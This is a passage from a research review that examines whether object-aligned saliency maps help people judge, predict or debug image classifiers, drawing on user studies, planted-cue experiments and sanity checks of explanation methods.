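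These masks may not accurately record what people would accept as a reason. To correct for unsteady hands, the researchers cut the drawings to "exact contour shapes". If those shapes were the outlines of the objects, the cut would also have removed any context that people had marked on purpose, such as the rails under a train.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, the same team (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) later compared their benchmark with people's subjective ratings and with evaluation against object masks. They report that their scoring method, used with the areas people had marked, was more effective than using object masks as the ground truth. This suggests that object masks are not the best available standard, but the method also replaced a fixed threshold with graded values, so some of the advantage may come from the scoring rather than the marked areas.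 They also found biases in how people rated the maps, so ratings need careful handling too.

Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, used the 100 pictures to test which networks and explanation methods agree best with "human perception", a term they use interchangeably with the marked areas. They tested four networks with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which scores whole regions of a picture. Of the eight combinations, a Swin Transformer had both the highest average IoU with the marked areas (0.264, with Grad-CAM) and the lowest (0.079, with XRAI).

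Nobody in that study judged the saliency maps. A low IoU means that a map differs from what people marked, but people might still accept it, just as participants in Zhao and colleagues' study accepted many maps that spilled outside the object. In all eight combinations, the share of the marked area that the maps missed was larger than the share of the maps' own region that fell outside the marked area. If people dislike missing parts more than spill, they might like these maps even less than the IoU suggests, but only ratings of the maps could show whether they do.

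### When people agree with the highlighted area

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) collected ratings for explanations that combine heatmaps with text. Their system finds the five internal patterns that contributed most to an image classifier's answer and highlights where each appears in the picture. GPT-4o then names each pattern and describes how it relates to the label. For a lizard that the classifier labelled "American chameleon", the patterns included "lizards", a scaly texture, and the green leaves around the animal.

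Twenty-one volunteers judged explanations for eight pictures. Asked about each pattern, they agreed in 61% of responses that the description identified the highlighted areas in the picture, disagreed in 26% and were unsure in the rest. They agreed in 65% of responses that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction.

People were much more likely to find an explanation useful when they agreed that its text identified the highlighted areas. When they agreed with this and also that the text named a real pattern, 89% found the explanation useful. The paper's text gives 92%, but that counts only responses that had also called the explanation reasonable. When people accepted the pattern but didn't agree about the areas, the figure was only about 35%, calculated from the published percentages.

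This doesn't show support for object alignment, because the researchers asked volunteers whether the text matched the highlight, not whether the highlight lay on the object. If the heatmap marked the leaves and the text mentioned leaves, a volunteer could agree and find the explanation useful, even though leaves are context. The researchers didn't compare ratings for patterns on the object with ratings for patterns in the background.

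For the most important pattern in each picture, 85% agreed about the highlighted areas and 92% found the explanation useful, whereas both figures were between 52% and 58% for the other four patterns. A clear match may make an explanation more useful. But the top pattern may often be close to the label itself, like "lizards" for a chameleon, and a volunteer who likes such an explanation may agree with every question about it. With 21 volunteers answering 40 sets of questions each, a few people's habits could also affect the percentages considerably.

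### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would show people a picture, its correct label and a highlighted region, and ask how good a reason the region is for the label. The instructions wouldn't mention objects, outlines or coverage, and the picture wouldn't have a line around the object. Researchers could draw the regions themselves, because studying people's judgements doesn't require a classifier. They could ask raters to suppose that a program had relied on the highlighted region, to avoid presenting the drawings as real explanations.

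The regions would have to vary separately in whether they lie on the object and in whether they help to identify it. In most photographs the two go together, so a high rating for a map of a dog's face could be due to either. For a picture of a train, with "bus" as the alternative, the researchers could use four regions:

| Highlighted region | On the train | Helps to tell it from a bus |
|---|---|---|
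| Couplings between the carriages | yes | yes |
| A row of windows | yes | no |
| Rails | no | yes |
| A patch of sky | no | no |

People will probably rate the windows higher than the rails if they judge a reason by whether it lies on the object, and lower if they judge it by whether it supports the label. Ratings of the couplings and the sky can't separate these possibilities, because in either case people will probably rate the couplings high and the sky low.

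The researchers could test which regions are helpful by showing each one alone to a separate group and recording how often people correctly choose "train" over "bus". They shouldn't decide this themselves. Existing collections would provide a start. *ML Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan) supplies both an object mask and the areas people marked for each picture. The researchers would still need to add regions of useful context.

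The four regions should be similar in size, brightness and tidiness, given how much appearance affected people's choices in Zhao and colleagues' study. Two larger maps, one covering the whole train and one covering the train and some of its surroundings, would test whether people want the object covered and whether they mind a map extending beyond it. If the map with the surroundings got the highest rating, people might just like large maps.

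Each rater should see only one map per picture, because several maps side by side would make it obvious that the researchers were varying the location. The experiment would need many raters and a random order for each, because when Zhao and colleagues tried showing one version at a time, responses varied a lot and depended on the order. It should also use familiar objects whose labels nobody would dispute, so that raters judge the map rather than the label. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study rated maps higher when they ended up agreeing with the model's diagnosis.

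A study could ask half the raters "why is this a train?" and the other half "why is this a train and not a bus?", following the distinction in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. If raters preferred maps that highlight the train's windows to maps that highlight the rails under both questions, and similar results held for many kinds of object, this would be good support for the claim that people think aligned maps give better reasons. If they preferred the rails, alignment scores would be penalizing explanations that people find convincing.

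## Whether aligned maps help people understand or check a classifier

A saliency map can help someone decide whether a particular label is right, or learn enough about a classifier to predict its output on new pictures. None of the experiments below directly compares aligned maps, unaligned maps and no maps, but one comes close because it includes maps that locate the object without using the classifier.

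### Checking labels with and without maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested whether maps help people judge a classifier's labels. (This is not the team that proposed ObAlEx.) They recruited 320 non-experts. About half judged ImageNet pictures, and the rest judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Participants first read a short definition of the label and saw three examples of the class, so they could attempt the question even if the class was new to them. They then saw each picture with the label ResNet-34 had chosen and its confidence, and said whether the label was right.

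One group had no further help. Two groups also saw a saliency map, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for small sets of pixels that give the label the highest score. Another group saw a map from a salient-object detector, a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class most similar to the photograph, based on the network's internal features.

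Each dataset supplied 150 pictures that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly, and 150 that the researchers had altered very slightly so that the network would mislabel them. The right answer was therefore "no" for two thirds of the pictures. The table shows how often each group answered correctly.

| Help beyond the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
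|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people who saw similar training pictures did significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM or the detector's maps. Performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map. On Stanford Dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar training pictures did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation.

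The researchers think training pictures helped on ImageNet because people could compare them with the photograph being classified. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. The heatmaps often highlighted only the main object, whether or not the label was right. With dogs, the training pictures often showed a nearly identical breed, which made a wrong label look right.

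### A map that ignores the classifier

The salient-object detector is the most informative control for object alignment. It never receives ResNet-34's label or internal values, so it would produce the same map for an image whether the label was "lorikeet" or "bee-eater". Its maps are meant to lie on the object, but they contain no information about the classifier.

On ImageNet, the detector's maps were not clearly more helpful than no map, though they should have been if highlighting the object were enough to help people. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation also showed no clear advantage over the detector, which we would expect them to have if maps helped by revealing what the classifier used.

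The maps may still have differed in usefulness. With just over 30 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about four percentage points, so a real benefit of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. The detector also didn't always find the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen show a dog picture in which it highlighted irrelevant areas, and they don't report alignment scores for its maps.

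The detector's five-point lead over Extremal Perturbation on Stanford Dogs probably arose because its maps made people more likely to reject labels, which raises the overall score when two thirds of the labels are wrong. On the unaltered dog pictures, half of which had wrong labels, people shown the detector's maps accepted 63% of the labels, compared with 73% for people shown Extremal Perturbation's. The detector group caught more of the wrong labels (46% against 32%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (71% against 79%).

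According to the researchers, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted a dog's whole face, which persuaded people even when the predicted breed was wrong. The detector tended to highlight the entire body, and people who expected a more specific clue dismissed the map. The face and the body both lie inside the object mask, so an EPG score wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of map.

### When acceptance pays off

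Most labels are right in ordinary use, so Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated how well people would do if easy, hard, right and wrong cases appeared in the same proportions as in the original datasets. This estimate is the most favorable to heatmaps. On ImageNet, people who saw only the label and confidence would correctly accept or reject the label 84.8% of the time, compared with up to 88.8% for people who also saw heatmaps. An automatic rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be right 80.8% of the time.

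People also gained from the detector's maps, so at least part of the gain doesn't depend on revealing anything about the classifier. Much of it seems to come from people accepting correct labels more often. When the network was right and confident, people accepted 92% of its labels without a map, 96% with the detector's maps and 98% with Grad-CAM. When the network was wrong and confident, they rejected 43% of its labels without a map, 44% with the detector's maps and 40% with Grad-CAM. A check would be most valuable for these confident errors, because the confidence score doesn't reveal them.

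Reassurance can improve a person's accuracy if the classifier is usually right. But it does little to help people check the classifier's answers, and with a worse classifier it would lead them to accept more errors. The estimates for dogs were also less favourable. On average, people with heatmaps or confidence scores alone did worse than the automatic rule.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found a similar readiness to accept wrong answers. Participants saw one prediction at a time, with its explanation but without the name of the predicted class, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of bird species, they believed 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 55%. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't establish how much of this trust came from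 the maps.

Another task in the same project tests separately whether people can tell what a classifier predicted and whether they can tell if it was right. People saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same picture, each for a different candidate class, again without class names. They picked the map for the class they thought was correct and the map for the class they thought the classifier had predicted. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy on each question.

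| Pictures and prediction | Picked the correct class | Picked the classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, classifier right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, classifier right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, classifier wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

The maps gave people some information about the classifier but did not help them correct it. When it misidentified a bird, people picked out the species it had chosen more than half the time, but they did little better than chance at picking out the correct one.

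*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE has people rate vague concepts on a numerical scale, which they do inconsistently. The objection mainly concerns HIVE's tests of classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. It could also apply to the confidence ratings for Grad-CAM, but picking one map out of four doesn't require a rating.

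### Whether better alignment goes with better decisions

Even if maps don't help much on average, better-aligned ones might help more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested this on the 150 correctly labelled pictures from each dataset by comparing each map's alignment with how often people judged that picture's label correctly. They used three alignment scores, all based on bounding boxes: IoU, the pointing game, and a test of whether a box around the salient region has an IoU above 0.5 with the object's box.

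For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game and 0.15 with the box test. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. People often judged a label correctly when the map's IoU was below 0.2.

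The experiment may have understated the relationship between alignment scores and people's accuracy. Only about two people saw each picture with each kind of map, so a picture's measured accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and much of the variation was luck. If luck accounted for half of it, the correlation of 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet would reflect a true correlation of 0.31. The other correlations would remain weak after the same correction, which would raise 0.07 only to 0.10.

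The choice of pictures could also weaken the correlations. People shown Grad-CAM maps accepted 89% of the correct ImageNet labels, which left little room for better maps to improve their answers. But they accepted only 78% of the correct labels for dogs, and those correlations were still negligible.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis, like the ObAlEx average, leaves out every picture the network got wrong. People check labels mainly to catch errors, and alignment could have a different effect on misclassified pictures. A map that fits the object closely might make a wrong label harder to reject, as the maps of dogs' faces seem to have done.

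The small positive correlation for Grad-CAM needn't mean that the maps helped people, either. A large, clear object is easy to recognize, and its size also raises the alignment score a map can get by chance. The researchers could test this by correlating each map's alignment with the accuracy of people who judged the same picture without a map. If that correlation were just as high, seeing the maps could not have caused the original one.

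Kim and colleagues also compared people's responses with the pointing game, the EPG score and IoU. They found almost no correlation between the alignment of Grad-CAM maps and people's confidence in the prediction, and no meaningful relationship between alignment and which of four maps people picked. Together, the two projects are decent evidence against a strong link between alignment and usefulness, though a weak link could exist.

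Attending to alignment may even hinder people. When Kim and colleagues told participants the true class of the ImageNet pictures, participants became slightly worse at picking the right map. The researchers suggest that the class name led people to favour whichever map best located the named object. This explanation is speculative, but it makes sense, because if all four maps cover the dog, the one that covers it best isn't necessarily the one for the right breed.

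### Which part the map shows

Maps could fail to help because people can already see the object. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) removed that advantage by showing only the most important 5% of each picture, according to people's gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI. They used the same lighthouses, windmills, rooms and landscapes as in the experiment on gaze and drawing. Participants saw a class name, then the visible region, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched.

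In the first experiment, 24 people could often answer by elimination. For example, they could tell that a dark square clearly wasn't a desert, even if it didn't look much like an office. For the second experiment, with 24 new people, the researchers took the wrong names from similar classes, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse or "dining room" for an office. The table shows how often people made mistakes in this harder version.

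| Type of picture | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Offices and dining rooms | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM did badly on lighthouses and windmills because it tended to miss the top of the tower. A region could lie entirely on the tower and still leave people unsure which kind of building it was. XRAI did badly on rooms because it favoured areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs, windows and computer screens. These regions stayed on objects, but many of the objects appear in both kinds of room or are hard to recognize in isolation. Grad-CAM more often showed the dishes on a dining table, which identify the room.

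In the third experiment, 32 of the participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each region depicted its class. The ratings largely matched the pattern of errors. For lighthouses and windmills, the regions people had drawn averaged 9.7, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For rooms, Grad-CAM averaged 7.2 and XRAI 4.5.

Müller and colleagues then gave the same regions to ResNet-152, the network that the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps explained. For images of lighthouses and windmills, it ranked the correct class among its top five for 80% of the drawn regions, 50% of the XRAI regions, 35% of the gaze regions and 30% of the Grad-CAM regions. It never did so for the rooms.

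Oddly, the network recognized more from people's drawings than from maps of its own evidence. Perhaps it relies on the whole tower more than the Grad-CAM maps suggest. But the low score for gaze suggests that the network may also have reacted to the shape of the black mask. The gaze regions showed much the same content as the drawings, in scattered blobs instead of a single patch, and people had no trouble with them.

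The results don't establish that maps are useful in practice, since anyone would do better with the whole image. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as basic research on what the regions contain. For object alignment, the results suggest that a region's importance depends on whether it distinguishes the class from the alternatives.

People sometimes need context to identify a scene. Müller and colleagues review an experiment by Zhang et al. (2019) in which people ranked 50 pieces of a complex scene by relevance. They tended to choose the object first and leave out its surroundings, while a network's ranking included more context. Other people were then shown the pieces one after another, and needed fewer of them to name the scene when they appeared in the network's order. The object-centred rankings made by people were therefore less useful to other people than the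 network's ranking.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on a new picture. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar pictures and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the picture whose result they had to predict.

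People with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's results, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra picture out of 14. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures.

The benefit seems to come mostly from pictures in which the network missed an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that all participants together predicted 36.7% of these misses. The 43.8% in their conclusion appears to be the figure for people with maps, because it fits that group's overall accuracy. If so, people without maps predicted only about 30%. Even 43.8% is worse than guessing, and the researchers caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate kinds of error.

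The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When people were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or a saddle. The figure was 55% for those without maps, who more often named the background or colour in general. But noticing an animal's legs doesn't tell someone how much the score would fall if the legs were hidden. The researchers also worry that maps may distract people from properties with no particular location, such as contrast or lighting. A map that highlights the horse could add to this distraction if the network fails because the picture is too dark.

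Maps that highlight areas outside the object can be informative in this kind of task. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a map for a correctly labelled train that highlights the rails beneath it, and another for a picture without a train, where the network apparently mistook some edges for rails. A person who had studied the first map might have predicted the error in the second picture. A map highlighting the carriages would have had a better alignment score but given no hint of that error.

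### Where maps did help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found a much larger benefit with a classifier that relied on the background. They adapted the wolf-and-husky experiment and trained a network that used snow or grass instead of the animal. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without seeing maps, and repeated this twice with new pictures. The network was wrong on half the pictures, so knowing huskies from wolves didn't help participants predict its answers.

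The researchers ran the same procedure with two other classifiers. One sorted leaves into two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. The other was ResNet-50, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants, divided among eight conditions, including one without maps and a control whose maps marked the visually striking parts of the picture, regardless of the classifier. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

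| Classifier | No map | Map that ignores the classifier | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM improved people's predictions about the husky-and-wolf classifier by 21 points, while the control maps didn't improve them at all. In the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, by contrast, maps that didn't depend on the classifier did about as well as the real ones. One likely reason is that people already expect a classifier to use the animal, so they learn little from a map that highlights it, whereas a map that highlights the snow corrects a false expectation. Forcing the husky-and-wolf classifier's maps onto the animal would have removed the information that made them useful.

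The results on leaf images give aligned maps more support. The clues were in the veins and edges, so useful maps presumably highlighted the leaf, and people who saw plain gradient maps did significantly better than people who saw no maps. Colin and colleagues didn't measure alignment, but their result suggests that maps highlighting an object can help when they pick out details people wouldn't find on their own.

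None of the six explanation methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because the maps show where to look but not what to look for, the limitation that Fel describes. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike. The pattern was strong, but it comes from three classifiers that differ in many other ways, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

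The most faithful maps weren't the most useful either. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the most salient pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Methods that did well on this test tended to help people less, and the researchers suggest that a map can be accurate but too complicated to understand. People may therefore need maps that are simple as well as faithful. This doesn't favour object-aligned maps, because a map of the snow under a husky can be just as simple as a map of the husky.

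### Misreading a map

A map can only help if people read it correctly, and they sometimes misread it even when choosing between an object and something beside it. The 50 online workers mentioned earlier did little better than guessing when they rated how much the network relied on a picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber and how much on a word printed at the bottom.

The researchers independently checked whether the networks relied more on the picture or the caption by removing the captions and seeing whether the networks still recognized the pictures. For cabs, the networks appeared to rely more on the picture. But workers who saw maps for a network trained with accurate captions thought the caption mattered more, and those who saw maps for a network trained with random captions noticed no clear difference.

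Maps that highlighted only the cab would have led these workers to the right answer. The same maps would have misled them about a network that relied on the caption, as some networks in the experiment did for cucumbers. Whenever maps from one of the two explanation methods led the workers to the more important concept, maps from the other did not, even though both methods were explaining the same network.

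## Tests on classifiers whose real evidence is known

In the experiment with printed captions, deleting them showed what the networks relied on without using saliency maps. The same approach can test the claim that a classifier relies on sound evidence if its saliency maps highlight the object. Researchers plant a cue in the training pictures, or move objects onto new backgrounds, and use the change in accuracy to confirm what the classifier relies on. They can then check whether its alignment score reflects this.

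### Digits with a coloured square

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, added a small coloured square to the top left corner of pictures of handwritten digits. In one training set the colour revealed the digit, with a red square on every 0, an orange square on every 1 and so on. In the other set the colours were random. They trained a small network on each set and made plain gradient maps for both networks. They then ran the pointing game twice, with the digit as the target on pictures with matching colours and the square as the target on pictures with random colours.

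| Squares in training | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Hits on the digit | Hits on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

An ordinary accuracy test with matching colours would have favoured the network that relied on the square. The pointing game identified the right network, and a developer could have run it without suspecting the squares. This result is the clearest support for the claim about sound evidence.

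The scores are still a rough guide to how much each network used the digit. A network that used only colour would get about 10% of the randomly coloured pictures right, because there are ten digits. The network trained on matching colours got 46.1%, so it must also have learned something about the digits' shapes. Yet its most salient pixel was on the digit in only 4.8% of the pictures with matching colours, which shows that the pointing game can miss secondary evidence.

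The better network's score also understates how sound its evidence was. Its most salient pixel missed the digit in about 30% of the pictures with matching colours. In the pictures with random colours, that pixel never fell on the square, so the misses were probably on the black background. Some of them may be noise, but black pixels can be good evidence. For example, filling the gaps on the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8, so those gaps help distinguish the two digits, but the digit mask leaves them out.

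The experiment works because the square is outside the digit. If the researchers had coloured the digits themselves, a network could have relied just as heavily on colour while its maps still highlighted the digit, and the alignment score would not have detected that reliance.

### Smiles and hair colour

The second experiment by Bang and colleagues used a more natural cue, hair color. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. The researchers exaggerated this pattern to 100 to 1 in one set of training pictures and removed it from another. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set to recognize smiles.

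On test pictures with a 10 to 1 bias, the biased network was right 93.6% of the time and the other network 91.8%. On balanced pictures, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the other network's was 92.4%. For the two combinations of hair and expression that were rare in training, the biased network's accuracy was 15% and 47%, both worse than guessing.

The researchers made Grad-CAM maps and used the mouth as the target. The most salient point was on the mouth in 26.3% of pictures for the unbiased network and in none for the biased one. Again, the score exposed a problem without anyone naming hair colour in advance. But the researchers had to assume that the mouth is the right evidence for a smile, which is a stronger assumption than that the evidence lies somewhere on the person.

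The biased network would probably have passed a test that used a mask of the whole person, because its maps often highlighted hair or an eyebrow, which are part of the person. The researchers didn't test such a mask, but they suggest widening the target to the whole face, since cheeks and eyes also show whether someone is smiling. That would score the unbiased network more fairly, but it would also count the biased network's maps as correct when they highlighted an eyebrow.

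### Three networks with the same accuracy

Bang and colleagues then trained three copies of the network on the balanced pictures, and all three reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The researchers compared the Grad-CAM maps with separate masks for parts of the face. The table shows how often the most salient point fell inside each mask.

| Network | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
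| A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The skin mask is large and includes the smaller features, so it can't be used to tell the networks apart. An object mask has the same weakness. Near-perfect scores from all three networks would suggest that they work alike, even though one apparently relies on the mouth, one on the nose and one on both.

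Network B's result also casts doubt on the mouth score as a test for bias. The network was trained on balanced pictures, yet its hit rate on the mouth was almost as low as the biased network's. The mouth masks in the two experiments weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer couldn't tell from a score near zero whether a network was using hair colour or the nose.

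This experiment lacks the step that makes the other two convincing, because the researchers didn't cover the mouths or noses and check whether accuracy fell. The maps are therefore the only evidence of what these networks use. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and noses are close to mouths, so the difference between B and C might be smaller than it looks. The researchers suggest that someone who expects people to wear face masks might choose a network that doesn't rely on the mouth, but it would be wise to test the network on people wearing masks first.

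### Alignment scores for 195 networks

Most networks have no planted cue, so Bang and colleagues also surveyed 195 existing ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet's bounding boxes as targets. The networks' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they ran on the 150 networks with convolutional layers. A score of 0.2 would therefore be among the best with plain gradients but among the poorer ones with Grad-CAM.

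Scores aren't comparable across different types of network either. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but the researchers point out that plain gradients tend to produce blocky maps for transformers because these networks process pictures in patches. The lower scores may therefore come from the maps rather than from the networks using worse evidence. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered less, since the two ranked the networks similarly (rank correlation 0.902).

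Networks with higher accuracy often did not have better-aligned explanations. A ResNeSt network with 85% accuracy had its most salient pixel inside the box in 45% of pictures, while a small MobileNet with 63% accuracy did so in 78%. Both are convolutional networks, so the problem with transformers doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the MobileNet's less focused maps scored well because ImageNet's boxes tend to cover large regions, and that some poorly performing networks may rely on bad cues within the object.

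If aligned networks had learned better reasons, their knowledge might carry over better to new pictures. The researchers tested this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They kept each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier on top with one example per class. Alignment on ImageNet was unrelated to accuracy on this task. But CIFAR-100 pictures typically contain a single object and little else, so the task is not a demanding test of background use. The result is therefore stronger evidence against alignment as a general sign of quality than against alignment as a check on backgrounds.

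### Maps that barely depend on the network

All of these scores assume that the maps reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and making new maps at each stage. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

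Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. A developer could therefore get a well-aligned map from a network that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation had the highest EPG score of the three methods in the study by Kares and colleagues, but these results make that score less impressive.

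In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorized the shuffled labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. They use a network with a single convolutional layer to show why the two look alike. There, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. In an even patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights are. Objects usually have more edges than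 the sky behind them, which could raise a map's alignment score even without training.

Black pixels have a value of 0, so multiplying the gradient by a picture of a white digit on a black background gives a map that is 0 everywhere except on the digit. Every such map with any saliency would have an EPG score of 1, even if the network recognized digits poorly. Integrated gradients with a black starting picture has the same property.

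On photographs, maps from these two methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. The absolute values kept a similar ranking, but the signs became unrelated to those in the original map almost at once. So the signs held most of the information that depended on training, and researchers who take absolute values before scoring alignment discard it.

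*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounded these results. It uses pictures with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The change of task is sensible because in a picture of one object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels. The new results partly restore the case for guided backpropagation, but the confound also makes an alignment score on a single-object picture poor evidence that the map depends on the network.

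### Cues that nobody suspects

The squares in the digit experiment were plainly visible in every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue went with a single class. For example, the tag appeared on X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

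The researchers confirmed what each network used by adding the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as normal only if less than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then compared the networks' maps for tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture.

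| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when it didn't, and for dogs the difference was small. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the network that used the tag. An alignment score could therefore fall because a picture contains a conspicuous tag, even if the tag has no effect on the label.

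The digit experiment produced no such false alarm, as the better network's most salient pixel was never on the square. Squares of random colours appeared throughout that network's training, so it could have learned to ignore them. A network can't learn to ignore a tag that first appears in testing, which may explain the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues found that reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect, and all four methods struggled to indicate it. They didn't calculate object alignment, but this kind of case would refute the claim about sound evidence, because the network demonstrably depends on the background and its maps don't reliably show it.

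A cue can also escape notice because most pictures don't contain it. A saliency map can't highlight a hospital tag in an X-ray that has none. Suppose a network's most salient pixel lies on the object in 70% of untagged pictures and 5% of tagged pictures, and 5% of the test pictures are tagged. The average hit rate would be about 67%, and a developer who saw only that average would have little reason to worry.

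The researchers also compared the two networks' maps for pictures without a cue, and concluded that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. Their similarity measure doesn't establish this. For the three methods other than guided backpropagation, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the conclusion is probably still right in practice, because any two networks may have different maps, and a developer with a suspect network usually has no normal one to compare it with.

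Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about such cues. The maps seem to have made people more hesitant without leading them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among people who received both a warning and an explanation based on named concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

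### Networks built by hand

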